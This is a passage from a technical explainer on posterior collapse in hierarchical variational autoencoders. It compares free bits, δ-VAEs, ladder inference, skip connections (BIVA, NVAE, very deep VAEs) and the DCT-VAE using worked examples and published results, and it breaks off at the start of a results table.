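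The layers of a hierarchy do not always need to hold equal shares of the information. A top layer that recorded only which of ten equally common digits an image shows would need ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however much detail the lower layers held. Pushing it towards an equal share would make it store information other than the digit's identity. Vahdat and Kautz use the coefficients only during warm-up and then set them all to 1, so the final training uses the ordinary ELBO and can redistribute information between layers. NVAE improved the best CIFAR-10 score among models that do not predict pixels one by one from 2.98 to 2.91 bits per dimension, but it also had a new architecture, so the score does not show whether balancing helped.

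### A guaranteed minimum KL

*Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs* (Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues, 2019) leaves the ELBO unchanged and restricts the prior and posterior so that the KL between them cannot fall below a chosen value δ. The simplest way is to fix their variances at different values. If the prior's standard deviation is 1 and the posterior's is always 0.5, the KL of each unit is at least 0.32 nats.

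However, a minimum KL does not guarantee that a unit carries any information about the image. A unit with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for every image meets the minimum, but all of its KL comes from the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. The minimum still helps indirectly, because it stops the encoder from matching the prior by adding noise. A less noisy unit is more useful to the decoder as soon as its mean starts to vary between images.

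For images, Razavi and colleagues used a sequence of latents, one for each row of pixels. In the prior, each latent is correlated with the one before it, with a correlation of α, while the posterior treats them as independent. For n rows and one unit per row, the KL is at least

½ [ (n − 2) ln(1 + α²) − ln(1 − α²) ].

With 32 rows and α at 0.5, the minimum KL is 3.5 nats per image. The model combined these latents with a strong autoregressive decoder and scored 2.83 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, the same as the decoder without latents. A second prior, trained to match the aggregate posterior, more than halved the KL at the same performance, which suggests that much of the original KL came from a mismatch between the first prior and the aggregate posterior. The remaining KL carried some information, since a linear classifier could identify the object in 68% of images from the latents of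 the highest-KL model.

Razavi and colleagues did not test the method on a stack of layers. It would fit most naturally at the top layer, where the prior is fixed. In a lower layer, a learned prior could match the posterior's fixed variance, and the minimum would disappear.

### Annealing and free bits on the same model

Razavi and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same medium-sized encoder and decoder. With linear annealing, the KL collapsed as soon as β came close to 1, although they tried a wide range of schedule lengths. Free bits produced models that used their latents, but training was difficult and sensitive to the settings. They attribute this partly to the sudden change in the objective's slope where the KL reaches the allowance. Kingma and colleagues had found that allowances across a sixteenfold range helped on the same dataset, but their decoder could not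 model the images without the latents.

Maaløe and colleagues compared KL annealing (warm-up) with free bits on text, using their own version of the sentence VAE of Bowman and colleagues and sentences from a large collection of books. With warm-up, the KL was 1.61 nats and the negative ELBO 42.09. For free bits, they started with a budget of 30 nats and lowered it whenever progress stalled. The KL was then 5.13 nats and the negative ELBO 42.41, so free bits kept more information in the latent variable but gave a slightly worse bound. A language model without latents did better than both, at 41.49.

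Both comparisons used autoregressive decoders, and neither used a deep stack. Sønderby and colleagues and Kingma and colleagues each trained stacks with and without one of the methods, but they used different data and architectures. Their results support using either method over using neither, but don't show which is better. A fair comparison would require training the same stack with each method, finishing every run on the ordinary ELBO, and reporting each layer's KL before and after that final stage.

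## What does ladder inference change, and where does it stop working?

Ladder inference computes each layer's posterior by combining information taken directly from the image with the model's prior. In 2016, this brought all five layers of a small hierarchy into use, while the best bottom-up encoder used four. The ladder encoder is more accurate, which removes a penalty on using the upper layers. But it leaves the generative model unchanged, so the upper layers have no new role, and the top layers of deeper Markov hierarchies still collapse.

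### Why bottom-up inference starves the upper layers

In a bottom-up encoder, each layer's random draw adds noise to the next layer's input. Suppose every layer has one unit, the image supplies a Gaussian signal of variance 1, and each layer copies the one below while adding noise of variance 0.25. Then z1 carries ½ ln(1 + 1/0.25) = 0.805 nats about the image. By z5 the noise variance has reached 1.25, and only ½ ln(1 + 1/1.25) = 0.294 nats remain. An encoder that computed z5 directly from the image, adding noise only once, would keep all 0.805 nats. Maaløe and colleagues say that upper layers collapse less often with a ladder encoder because it avoids this build-up of noise.

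The problem is worst early in training. If the posterior of z1 is still close to its prior, z1 contains almost no information about the image, so a bottom-up encoder can pass almost none to z2.

A bottom-up encoder also shares no parameters with the generative model. Sønderby and colleagues suggest that this causes trouble at the start of training, when the encoder has to match a highly variable generative distribution. For instance, if a unit's posterior has mean 0.4 and variance 0.2, and its prior has mean 0 and variance 0.25, the KL divergence is 0.33 nats. If an update to the generative model moves the prior's mean to 1, the divergence rises to 0.73 nats and stays there until the encoder adjusts.

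*Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* describes two more problems: gradients that pass through several sampled layers are noisy, and the encoder and the generative model factorise in incompatible ways. The second needs qualifying, because in a Markov hierarchy the true posterior does factorise from the bottom up, as p(z1|x) p(z2|z1) and so on. The difficulty is the shape of p(z1|x). If a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7, and z1 has a separate cluster for each, the true posterior of z1 has two peaks. A bottom-up encoder with Gaussian outputs has to cover both peaks with a single Gaussian. A ladder encoder can sample z2 first, which selects one digit, and then place z1 in the matching cluster.

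### Up through the network and back down

The ladder VAE of Sønderby and colleagues processes an image in five steps:

1. A deterministic upward pass computes hidden layers d1 from the image, d2 from d1, and so on to dL, without any sampling.
2. From each di, the encoder computes a mean m and a variance v for every unit of zi. These describe the evidence from the image.
3. At the top, the encoder uses this evidence alone as the posterior and draws zL from it.
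4. The generative model takes that draw and computes the prior for the layer below, with mean μp and variance σp².
5. The encoder merges the prior with the evidence for that layer and draws a sample from the result. Steps 4 and 5 repeat down to z1, from which the decoder computes the image.

The merger weights each side by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

1/σq² = 1/v + 1/σp²

μq = σq² (m/v + μp/σp²).

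Suppose the evidence has mean 2 and variance 1, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 0.25. The precisions are 1 and 4, so the posterior has precision 5 and variance 0.2. Its mean is (2 × 1 + 0 × 4)/5 = 0.4, much closer to the prior mean because the prior is more precise.

The posterior from the earlier example now moves with the prior. If the prior's mean changes to 1, the posterior's mean changes to 1.2 in the same step, and the KL divergence falls to 0.09 nats. If the prior's mean moves away from the evidence, to −1, the divergence rises to 0.73 nats, compared with 3.93 nats for a posterior whose mean stayed at 0.4.

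The merger is Bayes' rule for a Gaussian prior and Gaussian evidence, and it suits a Markov hierarchy well. There, the true posterior of a layer given the one above is

p(zi | zi+1, x) ∝ p(zi | zi+1) p(x | zi).

The second factor doesn't depend on zi+1, so the encoder can compute the evidence on the way up, before it has sampled anything. The approximation is to treat that factor as a Gaussian with independent units. In the two-layer Gaussian example with weight w, evidence with mean x and variance 0.25 gives the exact posterior of z1 for every w.

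Sønderby and colleagues also mention "explaining away", which is hard for a purely bottom-up network. For example, a dark patch on a lawn could be a shadow or a black dog, and knowing that the scene contains a sunlit tree makes the dog less likely. In a ladder encoder, a sample of z2 that represents the tree can shift the prior of z1 towards a shadow before the encoder interprets the patch.

### When a ladder unit collapses

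With this merger, a unit in any layer below the top collapses exactly when its evidence has zero precision. The posterior then has the prior's mean and variance, so the KL divergence is zero. Any precision above zero makes the posterior narrower than the prior, so the divergence is positive even when the two means agree.

In practice, the encoder outputs a finite variance, so the precision never reaches zero. But with an evidence variance of 100 in the example above, the KL would be only about 0.00005 nats. The formula also prevents a ladder posterior from being wider than its prior, even for an image that warrants more uncertainty than usual.

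The top layer is an exception, because the encoder doesn't merge its evidence with the prior. It collapses when the evidence has mean 0 and variance 1 for every image. The top layer also has the least flexible posterior in the ladder. For a given image, q(zL|x) is a single Gaussian with independent units, whereas the units in each lower layer can be correlated once we average over the draws above it. In BIVA, Maaløe and colleagues made part of the upward pass random again to give the upper layers a richer covariance.

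### The 2016 experiments

Sønderby and colleagues compared bottom-up and ladder encoders on the same generative models of up to five layers. They also tested batch normalisation, which rescales the input to each hidden unit so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 across a small batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. The table gives their results for five-layer models, where a higher log-likelihood is better. NORB is a set of grey-scale photographs of toys.

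| Model | MNIST layers in use | Omniglot log-likelihood | NORB log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 2 | −110.46 | 2654 |
| Bottom-up, batch normalisation | 3 | −105.45 | 3198 |
| Bottom-up, batch normalisation and warm-up | 4 | −102.48 | 3422 |
| Ladder, batch normalisation and warm-up | 5 | −102.11 | 3455 |

The layer counts come from plots of samples from each layer. Batch normalisation and warm-up each brought roughly one more layer into use, and the ladder encoder brought in the last one.

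On MNIST, the plain VAE gained nothing from layers beyond the first. With batch normalisation and warm-up, the bottom-up model improved up to three layers, where its ELBO was −87.49 nats. The ladder model improved with every layer, reaching −85.23 nats with five, although each new layer helped less than the one before.

Much of that 2.26-nat difference comes from a tighter bound. Sønderby and colleagues also estimated the log-likelihood more closely by combining 5,000 draws from the encoder per image. On this estimate, the ladder model scored −82.12 and the best bottom-up model −82.74, a difference of 0.62 nats. Even this may slightly overstate the ladder model's advantage, because the estimate is still a lower bound and is tighter for a better encoder.

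The ladder model also spread its KL more evenly across layers, whereas in the bottom-up models the lowest layers had the highest KL and the top layers had little or none. The two encoders' layer terms are not quite comparable, because a bottom-up encoder's term for z2 includes information about the noise in z1 as well as about the image. In the two-layer example at w = 0.9, that term is 0.830 nats, although z2 carries only 0.522 nats about x. (The term for z1 is then −0.025, which brings the total to the usual 0.805.) This difference overstates how much the bottom-up models use their upper layers, so the finding that they made little use of them holds.

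On Omniglot, depth mattered less. The ladder model scored −102.63 with two layers, −102.18 with three and −102.11 with five. The top two layers together added only 0.07 nats, so a layer can be active and still contribute almost nothing to the likelihood. With two layers, the ladder model did no better than the bottom-up model with the same training aids, which scored −102.61.

No model on NORB gained from more than three layers. The ladder model had the best score, 3519 with three layers, against 3492 for the best bottom-up model. But it scored 211 nats worse than the bottom-up model when both had two layers, and 33 worse when both had four. Sønderby and colleagues found the Gaussian decoder for these photographs harder to train than the one for black-and-white digits, and suggest that this is why the top layers contributed less. An earlier version of their paper reports that the ladder model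 was sometimes unstable on this dataset, so small differences between its scores probably mean little.

### What produced the improvement?

The encoder accounts for the difference between the ladder and bottom-up models, since their generative models had the same form and their encoders were of similar size. As Kingma and colleagues note, maximising the ELBO both raises the likelihood and reduces the encoder's error. A better encoder can therefore raise the ELBO of an unchanged generative model, and it can also lead training to better parameters for that model. The 0.62 nats on MNIST suggest that training with the ladder encoder did find somewhat better parameters.

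Batch normalisation improved the Omniglot scores much more than the ladder did. In the five-layer models, it added 5.01 nats, warm-up added another 2.97, and the ladder encoder added a further 0.37. Sønderby and colleagues report that batch normalisation helped every model and was especially important for the ladder. All the ladder models in their comparison used both batch normalisation and warm-up, so the results show only what a ladder adds to a bottom-up model already trained with both.

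*Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes the benefit of batch normalisation as surprising, because it adds noise to training, and says it is not fully understood. The Ladder Network, an earlier model from which the ladder VAE takes its name, may offer a clue. It learns to classify images partly by removing noise from its own hidden layers. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (2015) explains that this training has a trivial solution, in which the encoder outputs constants, because constants are the easiest values to denoise. Batch normalisation prevents this by forcing each value to vary across the batch.

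A collapsed VAE layer resembles that trivial solution, since its encoder outputs the same distribution for every image. Normalising the hidden layers may help by giving the upper layers a signal that always differs between images. In the earlier version of the ladder VAE paper, batch normalisation was essential for activating units above z2 but didn't change the number of active units in z1, which fits this explanation. Normalisation doesn't guarantee that a layer will be used, though, because the encoder's later weights can discard the variation. The bottom-up model with batch normalisation alone still had two idle layers.

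The ladder encoder combines three changes: a deterministic path from the image to each layer, sampling from the top down, and a merging step that reuses the generative model's prior. Sønderby and colleagues did not test these separately in their main comparison. In the earlier version of their paper, the encoder had its own top-down networks, and sharing them with the generative model brought no improvement in initial experiments. The model with separate networks already used more layers than the bottom-up models, so parameter sharing is probably not the main reason ladder models use more layers. The earlier version attributed the difference to the deterministic path.

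The direct path also proved important in the original Ladder Network. In *Deconstructing the Ladder Network Architecture*, Pezeshki, Fan and colleagues (2016) removed the network's parts one at a time and measured the error in classifying MNIST digits. With 100 labelled examples, removing the lateral connections, which link each encoder layer to the matching decoder layer, raised the error from 1.86% to 16.39%. The rule for merging the two signals mattered less. A weighted average much like the ladder VAE's had an error of 1.06%, about the same as the 1.09% of the original, more complicated rule, but a weighted sum with fixed weights had an error of 5.03%. These networks classify images and have no KL term, so the results apply to posterior collapse only by analogy.

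Ladder inference uses a precision-weighted formula to merge the evidence with the information from above. In BIVA, Maaløe and colleagues replaced this formula with networks that take both as inputs, and all the layers stayed active. The exact formula is therefore not necessary for keeping layers in use, although BIVA also differs from the ladder VAE in other ways.

### A better encoder for the same generative model

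Zhao and colleagues accept that the ladder encoder performs better, but argue that the basic problem remains because the ladder VAE still generates images with a Markov hierarchy. Their proof that alternating between the encoder and decoder for z1 can reproduce the data also covers ladder encoders, since it makes no assumption about how the encoder factorises. A better encoder even brings the model closer to the proof's conditions, which include an exact posterior.

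They also argue that the generative model limits what kind of hierarchy it can learn. At the optimum, the encoder's distribution of each layer given those above must match the model's, which is usually Gaussian. The poses of a spaniel, for example, may fall into separate groups such as standing and lying down, which a single Gaussian for z2 fits badly. This mainly restricts how the layer represents poses, since the network below could still map one half of a Gaussian to standing dogs and the other half to lying ones.

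The two-layer example partly supports the main objection, because an active top layer scores no better than an empty one even with an exact encoder. Whether training produces an active or an empty top layer therefore depends on the starting point, the warm-up and gradient noise.

The objection is weaker if it means that the upper layers of a trained ladder model do nothing. In the earlier version of their paper, Sønderby and colleagues replaced a layer's input from above with standard Gaussian noise and generated digits from there down. The digits looked good when generation started at the top layer and got worse the lower it started. In that model, good digits required the upper layers to determine the values of z1.

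The ladder VAE paper appeared a year before the objection, so it doesn't address it. Lars Maaløe and Ole Winther, who both worked on the ladder VAE, came closest to replying in 2019 with BIVA. In that work, they and their colleagues changed the generative model itself so that the image depends on every layer.

### Deeper ladders

Maaløe and colleagues made that change because the top layers of ladder models still tended to stay inactive as the hierarchy grew. For example, their 15-layer ladder model used only its lowest seven layers.

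The ladder's deterministic path runs only upwards. Evidence from the image reaches z15 without passing through any samples, but z15's contribution to the image must pass down through fourteen sampled layers. If every link in the Gaussian example has w = 0.9, then under exact inference z8 holds 0.101 nats of information about the image and z15 holds only 0.021. A small error in the encoder could easily outweigh that. Raising w to 0.99 leaves 0.463 nats in z15, but then each layer is nearly a copy of the one above, and the other fourteen share the remaining 0.342 nats.

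When a ladder model is trained, the gradient of the reconstruction term reaches the encoder for z15 only through the samples of all the layers below. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* lists this as a fault of hierarchical VAEs in general, including those with top-down inference, because sampling through a long chain of layers takes a lot of computation and sending gradients back through it can make training unstable. With five layers, the chain was short enough for the top layer to stay in use on MNIST, but on NORB the top layer had already stopped improving the scores.

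## Do skip connections let very deep hierarchies use all their layers?

Skip connections have kept all or nearly all layers active in hierarchies with 15 to 78 stochastic layers. They give each layer a route to the image that avoids the random draws below it. Some of these networks also needed free bits or a particular way of enlarging their coarse layers. An active upper layer may hold only a small share of the image's detail, so it does not necessarily summarise the image.

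### A path around the lower layers

A hierarchy with skips passes a deterministic state down the stack alongside the samples. At each layer, the model computes the prior of zi from this state, draws zi, and combines the draw with the state. Each layer's prior therefore depends on all the layers above it. The decoder computes the image from the final state, so the image depends on every layer.

For a simple example, give each of 15 layers one independent standard Gaussian unit and let

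x = a1 z1 + a2 z2 + … + a15 z15 + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.25 and the squares of the weights sum to 1. With exact inference the total KL is 0.805 nats, as in the earlier two-layer example. If a15 is 0.9, the top layer carries ½ ln(1.25 / 0.44) = 0.522 nats about x, however many layers lie below it. The earlier Markov chain, which left z15 only 0.021 nats at w = 0.9, would need a w of about 0.9925 to match this, with each layer almost a copy of the one above.

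The skips make this copying unnecessary, but they don't reward use of the top layer. If a15 is zero and the other layers take over its share, the total KL and the ELBO stay the same. Whether the top layer is worth using still depends on the data, the encoder and the rest of the network.

### Skip-VAE: one latent layer, many decoder layers

Dieng and colleagues studied skips in 2018 in VAEs with a single stochastic layer. In an ordinary decoder, only the first hidden layer receives z, and each later layer can lose some of what z contained. Their Skip-VAE feeds z into every hidden layer:

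h(next) = g(A f(h) + B z),

where f is the ordinary decoder layer, A and B are learned weights, and g is a nonlinear function that the last layer omits.

According to their Theorem 1, deleting the skip connections from a Skip-VAE cannot increase the mutual information between x and z. The proof uses the data processing inequality, which compares quantities within one model. The inequality does not justify the proof's step from the model with skips to the model without them, because deleting the skips changes how x depends on h.

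A counterexample shows that the theorem needs another condition. If the hidden layer h copies z and the last layer outputs h − z, the skip connection cancels the ordinary path. The output is then always zero, so x carries no information about z. Without the skip connection, the output is z, and the mutual information between x and z rises to 0.805 nats when the noise variance is 0.25.

A weaker claim does hold. Skips do not reduce the amount of information a decoder can be trained to use, because a Skip-VAE whose skip weights are close to zero behaves almost like an ordinary VAE. But neither claim predicts the result of training the two models separately. An ordinary VAE differs from a Skip-VAE with its skips removed, because training adjusts all its weights to work without skips. Dieng and colleagues also treat the theorem as a constraint on training and derive from it an extra term that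 rewards mutual information. But if every Skip-VAE met the constraint automatically, it would have no effect and the extra term would vanish.

The experiments are better evidence. On MNIST, Dieng and colleagues used 20 latent units and varied the number of layers in an autoregressive decoder called PixelCNN.

| Decoder layers | KL, plain (nats) | KL, skips (nats) | Active units, plain | Active units, skips | ELBO, plain | ELBO, skips |
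|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.31 | 13.40 | 20 | 20 | −89.64 | −89.22 |
| 3 | 10.12 | 10.71 | 16 | 16 | −84.38 | −84.03 |
| 6 | 8.82 | 9.77 | 11 | 13 | −83.19 | −82.81 |
| 9 | 7.14 | 9.34 | 8 | 13 | −83.06 | −82.55 |

The skips helped most in the deepest decoder, as we would expect if a long path makes z harder to use. They slowed the decline in KL but didn't stop it. On Omniglot, the model with a nine-layer decoder kept all 20 units active with skips, but only 11 without them. The Skip-VAE had slightly more parameters, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because the plain model used its latents less as it grew.

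With a simpler decoder that doesn't read earlier pixels, skip connections raised the number of active units from 11 to 21 out of 50 and the ELBO from −97.09 to −93.79. The estimated mutual information was 9.21 nats in both models. That is ln 10,000, the maximum possible information about which of 10,000 images z encodes, and MNIST has 10,000 test images. The estimate had therefore reached its ceiling and could not show whether the extra units carried new information.

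Text was harder. On Yahoo questions and answers, the plain VAE had a KL of 0.005 nats and no active units, and the Skip-VAE had 0.34 nats and one active unit out of 32. Dieng and colleagues then added skips to a semi-amortised VAE, which improves the encoder's output for each text with ten optimisation steps. The KL rose from 5.47 to 15.05 nats and the number of active units from 14 to all 32, but the ELBO worsened from −327.5 to −330.3. The estimated mutual information was 7.47 nats, so about half of the 15.05 nats came from a mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior.

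### Skips between stochastic layers

Maaløe and colleagues tested skip connections in a real hierarchy in 2019. The first of the two changes their model, BIVA, makes to the ladder VAE is a deterministic downward path. At each layer, the network joins the latent sample to the features from above and passes both on, so the decoder receives information from every layer.

BIVA's second change is to the encoder. Each layer below the top is split into two groups of latents. The encoder samples one group on the way up, using the image and the samples below, and the other on the way down, using information from both directions. The generative model treats the two groups alike. Because the upward samples are random, the units of the top layer can be correlated for a given image.

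Maaløe and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 to separate the effects of the two changes. LVAE is the ladder VAE, and LVAE+ adds only the downward path.

| Model | Stochastic layers | Parameters (millions) | Layers in use | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVAE | 15 | 72.36 | lowest 7 | 3.60 |
| LVAE+ | 15 | 73.35 | all | 3.41 |
| LVAE+ | 29 | 119.71 | not reported | 3.45 |
| BIVA | 15 | 102.95 | all | 3.12 |

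Comparing the first two rows gives the clearest evidence that skip connections prevent upper layers from collapsing. The downward path brought eight more layers into use and added only 1.4% more parameters. The score improved by 0.19 bits per dimension, or about 580 bits per image.

BIVA's encoder improved the score by a further 0.29, although all the layers of the 15-layer LVAE+ were already active. BIVA had 40% more parameters than that network, but size and depth alone do not explain the gain, because BIVA also beat the 29-layer LVAE+, which had more parameters and as many groups of latents.

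All four networks were trained with free bits, so the experiment does not show that skip connections would have kept every layer active without free bits. The KL plots also do not show how much each layer contributed to the score.

Maaløe and colleagues also tried BIVA on sentences, with seven stochastic layers and a decoder that reads the earlier words. Its KL was 10.15 nats, about twice that of their single-layer VAE trained with free bits, but its negative ELBO of 42.34 was almost the same as that VAE's. The language model without latents still did better. As with the Yahoo texts, more information in the latents brought little or no benefit when the decoder could already predict the words.

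### Residual networks with dozens of layers

Kingma and colleagues had built a hierarchy with skips in 2016, three years before BIVA. Their residual VAE uses residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input instead of replacing it:

new state = old state + F(old state, zi).

Each block of the network contains many deterministic hidden units and a few stochastic ones. The block adds a term F to the state, so if F is small, the state passes through almost unchanged. The final state determines the image.

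They compared the two directions of inference at several depths on CIFAR-10. With Gaussian posteriors and 12 layers, top-down inference had no advantage, scoring 3.46 bits per dimension against 3.44 for bottom-up. They then made the posteriors more flexible with inverse autoregressive flow, which applies a series of invertible transformations to the encoder's samples. In one comparison with these posteriors, top-down inference did better, scoring 3.28 against 3.38. Their bottom-up encoder also had residual connections, so information from the image could reach the upper layers without passing through every sample below. This may be why the direction of inference mattered less than it had for Sønderby and colleagues.

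The residual path did not solve the whole problem, since free bits still helped their 24-layer network to use its layers.

Vahdat and Kautz combine each sample with deterministic features in NVAE and pass the result on to the next group. For photographs of faces, NVAE has 36 groups of latents, which start on an 8 × 8 grid and end on a 128 × 128 grid. The encoder outputs each unit's posterior relative to its prior. If the prior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the posterior has mean μ + Δμ and standard deviation σΔσ, and the KL is

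½ (Δμ² / σ² + Δσ² − ln Δσ² − 1).

The encoder outputs the posterior's parameters relative to the prior's, so the posterior moves with the prior, much as in a ladder VAE. But this relative form might also make collapse easier, because an encoder that always outputs Δμ = 0 and Δσ = 1 matches the prior exactly. Vahdat and Kautz tested this in a 40-group network and found that the relative form hardly changed the number of active channels and lowered the KL by 0.04 bits per dimension.

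On CIFAR-10, 29 of NVAE's 30 latent groups stayed active. Vahdat and Kautz credit KL balancing, but the groups remained in use after balancing ended at about 25,000 training steps, so they did not need it throughout training.

In 2020, Child trained a very deep VAE without free bits or warm-up. It has a residual path like that of Kingma and colleagues, and he reports no collapse in any network that used nearest-neighbour upsampling to enlarge its grids. This upsampling copies each value into a block of neighbouring positions and has no weights to learn.

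Child's plots of cumulative KL for three 73-layer networks show that residual connections and the upsampling method greatly affect how many layers are empty. The network without residual connections in the downward blocks had 45 empty layers. The network with residual connections and a learned upsampler had 13, and the one with residual connections and nearest-neighbour upsampling had none.

The first of these networks suggests that a deterministic path is not enough if it runs through many learned transformations. A signal that kept 90% of its strength at each step would have less than 1% left after 45 steps. A residual connection lets the signal pass without this repeated loss. A learned upsampler may cause a similar problem where the resolution increases, because its weights can scramble information from the coarse layers early in training.

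Upsampling cannot explain why Kingma and colleagues needed free bits, because their network upsampled only after the last stochastic layer. Child also made the initial output of each residual block smaller in deeper networks and skipped training updates with extremely large gradients. Without the smaller initial outputs, a 75-layer network failed to train. These measures may have helped keep the upper layers in use, but Child did not test how they affected each layer's KL.

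### What does more depth add?

Adding layers usually adds parameters too, so Child designed an experiment that changed only the depth. He took a 48-layer network for ImageNet-32 and gave several consecutive blocks the same input, so their latents could not depend on one another. A group of 16 such blocks counts as one stochastic layer but keeps the same number of latents and parameters.

| Stochastic layers | Parameters (millions) | Test loss (bits per dimension) |
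|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 41 | 4.18 |
| 12 | 41 | 4.06 |
| 24 | 41 | 3.98 |
| 48 | 41 | 3.95 |

This is strong evidence that dependence between layers improves the model. Going from 3 to 48 layers gained about 1,075 bits per image, but the returns diminished, and the last doubling added only 0.03 bits per dimension.

Other networks got worse as they grew deeper. The 29-layer LVAE+ performed worse than the 15-layer one, and Vahdat and Kautz saw a similar decline in small versions of NVAE that used BIVA's normalisation and activation function. The loss fell from 3.36 to 3.27 bits per dimension between 10 and 20 groups of latent variables, then rose to 3.31 with 40. With batch normalisation and a different activation function, it fell steadily, from 3.34 to 3.23 to 3.16. LVAE+'s decline may therefore reflect difficulty in training rather than a limit on useful depth.

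On ImageNet-32, Child's 78-layer network scored 3.80 with 119 million parameters, and a 28-group NVAE scored 3.92 with 268 million. This larger comparison supports the same conclusion but is less controlled, because the two networks differed in much more than depth.

### Important upper layers, or detail spread over many layers?

One reason to expect upper layers to matter is that the units within a layer are independent given the layers above. Suppose that in photographs of faces, both eyes are blue or both are brown, with equal probability. If separate units in z1 record the colour of each eye and nothing above them does, each unit has a KL of 0.69 nats, for a total of 1.39. If one unit higher up records the colour, it has a KL of 0.69 nats, and the two lower units can copy it without adding any more. The upper unit therefore raises the ELBO by 0.69 nats. A decoder that could colour both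 eyes from a single unit in z1 would raise it by the same amount, but convolutional layers near the data often have limited receptive fields.

Vahdat and Kautz cite long-range patterns like this as a reason for their coarse-to-fine design. Child's results on faces fit this explanation, since the few latents in the coarse layers largely determined the global features. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) adds weaker evidence from an NVAE trained on faces. An attacker needed to consider only the upper groups of latents to mislead the network with a small change to its input.

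Yet a hierarchy can keep every layer active without learning any abstraction. Child constructs such a hierarchy to prove that a deep VAE can imitate an autoregressive model. The VAE has one layer for each colour value in the image. The encoder copies the values into the layers in order, starting at the top, and each layer's prior predicts its value from those above. The decoder then copies the latents into the image. A 32 × 32 colour image needs 3,072 layers. The top layer is informative, but it records only one colour value of one pixel.

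Shirvani (2026) similarly describes the very deep VAE as a chain of priors that acts like an autoregressive model over the latent space. The gain from depth in Child's experiment fits this description, because a longer chain lets the model capture more dependence among its latents, whether they represent a face's pose or its skin texture.

Child also tried placing the 48 layers on different grids. The loss was 3.98 with 18 layers on the two coarsest grids, 1 × 1 and 4 × 4, and 3.95 with only 6 there and the rest on finer grids. The difference is small, but it suggests that a few coarse layers were enough and that most of the benefit of depth came from modelling detail. The coarse layers may still be important, since global features may take few bits to describe.

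Zhao and colleagues objected that z1 alone can reproduce the data. Child replied that z1 may have thousands of units in an image model, so repeatedly encoding and decoding could take far too long to produce a fair sample. A hierarchy makes sampling practical because it needs only a single downward pass. The upper layers are therefore useful even if z1 contains enough information to rebuild the image, but their role could again be to organise detail.

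Later work found that many layers in these networks perform similar operations. *A Multi-Resolution Framework for U-Nets with Applications to Hierarchical VAEs* (Falck, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares the residual blocks to steps in a numerical simulation of a continuous random process. Each step adds a small change to the current state, and all the blocks at a given grid size approximate the same process. If so, those blocks may not need separate weights.

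Falck and colleagues tested this by repeating blocks with shared weights. Their networks matched the best hierarchical VAEs with about half as many parameters, and some had the deepest stochastic hierarchies trained up to that time. The state encoded how far the process had run, so a shared block could act differently at different steps.

This makes it less likely that 70 layers form 70 distinct levels of abstraction. Layers on the same grid look more like repeated refinements, and the role of the layers seems to change more from one grid to the next. Falck and colleagues also show that average pooling, which shrinks a grid by averaging neighbouring values, is equivalent to dropping the finest level of a Haar wavelet decomposition. This decomposition is a standard way of splitting an image into averages and differences. If two neighbouring values are 6 and 2, the coarser grid keeps their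 average, 4, and loses the difference between them.

Layers that share weights can still have latents that add new information, however, because the shared block receives a different state each time, just as one rule for predicting the next word can produce a whole sentence. To test whether the latents are redundant, we would have to remove some of the repeated layers, retrain the network, and compare its likelihood and the large-scale structure of its samples with those of the original.

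## Can the top layer be made informative by fixing how it is computed?

Computing the top layer with a fixed function of the image can make it informative, but not necessarily abstract. If the top latent is, for example, a blurred copy of the image, training cannot remove the information it carries. A 2023 model of this kind used more of its latents than an ordinary hierarchy and had a slightly better likelihood, although most of its latents were still unused. Diffusion models fix the whole encoder instead, and they generate convincing images even though their top layer is almost pure noise.

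### Why a fixed top layer stays informative

Let zL = f(x), where f has no trainable parameters and its outputs are discrete. The encoder then puts all its probability on one value of zL, and the top layer's KL term becomes −log p(f(x)). Its average over the dataset is

H(f(x)) + KL(q(zL) ‖ p(zL)),

where H(f(x)) is the entropy of f's outputs and q(zL) is the aggregate posterior. Training cannot change the entropy. It can lower only the second part, by fitting the prior to the outputs of f.

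Suppose f records an image's overall brightness as one of four equally common levels. The entropy of the level is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the prior gives the levels probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the term is 1.82 nats, and training can remove only the extra 0.43 nats.

Fixing the top layer also favors solutions in which the layers below use it. In the two-layer Gaussian example, an active top layer left the total loss unchanged. Here the loss includes the 1.39 nats whether or not the model uses that information, so using it to reduce the lower layers' part of the loss lowers the total.

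The guarantee covers only the encoder. If the rest of the model did not use zL, the true posterior of zL would equal its prior, even though f(x) still varied from image to image. Training on the ELBO discourages this, because the ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by at least −log p(f(x)|x). For example, if two values of zL each have posterior probability 1/2 for an image, this minimum gap is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

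### The DCT-VAE

Kuzina and Tomczak chose the discrete cosine transform (DCT) for f. The DCT, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Their model, the DCT-VAE, computes its top latent, called the context, in four steps:

1. Apply the DCT to each colour channel.
2. Keep only a small square of low-frequency coefficients.
3. Divide each coefficient by its largest absolute value in the training data.
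4. Round the results, so that they take discrete values.

For example, a row of four pixels with values 8, 6, 2, 0 has DCT coefficients of 8, 6.3, 0 and −0.4. If we keep only the first two, round them to whole numbers (8 and 6) and invert the transform, we get 7.9, 5.6, 2.4, 0.1, which preserves the gradient. The same steps turn the striped row 8, 0, 8, 0 into 6.0, 4.8, 3.2, 2.0, which loses the stripes.

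The context has 36 numbers for an MNIST digit, 49 for an Omniglot character and 108 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, or about 3 to 6% of the pixel values. The model turns the context back into a blurred image and feeds that image to the decoder at every resolution, so the context also acts as a skip connection. To generate a new image, the model needs a prior that can produce realistic contexts. Kuzina and Tomczak use a small diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. They train it together with the rest of the network.

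One experiment compared the DCT-VAE with a nearly identical network that had no context. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, in bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and in nats for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Active units, no context | Active units, DCT-VAE | Score, no context | Score, DCT-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
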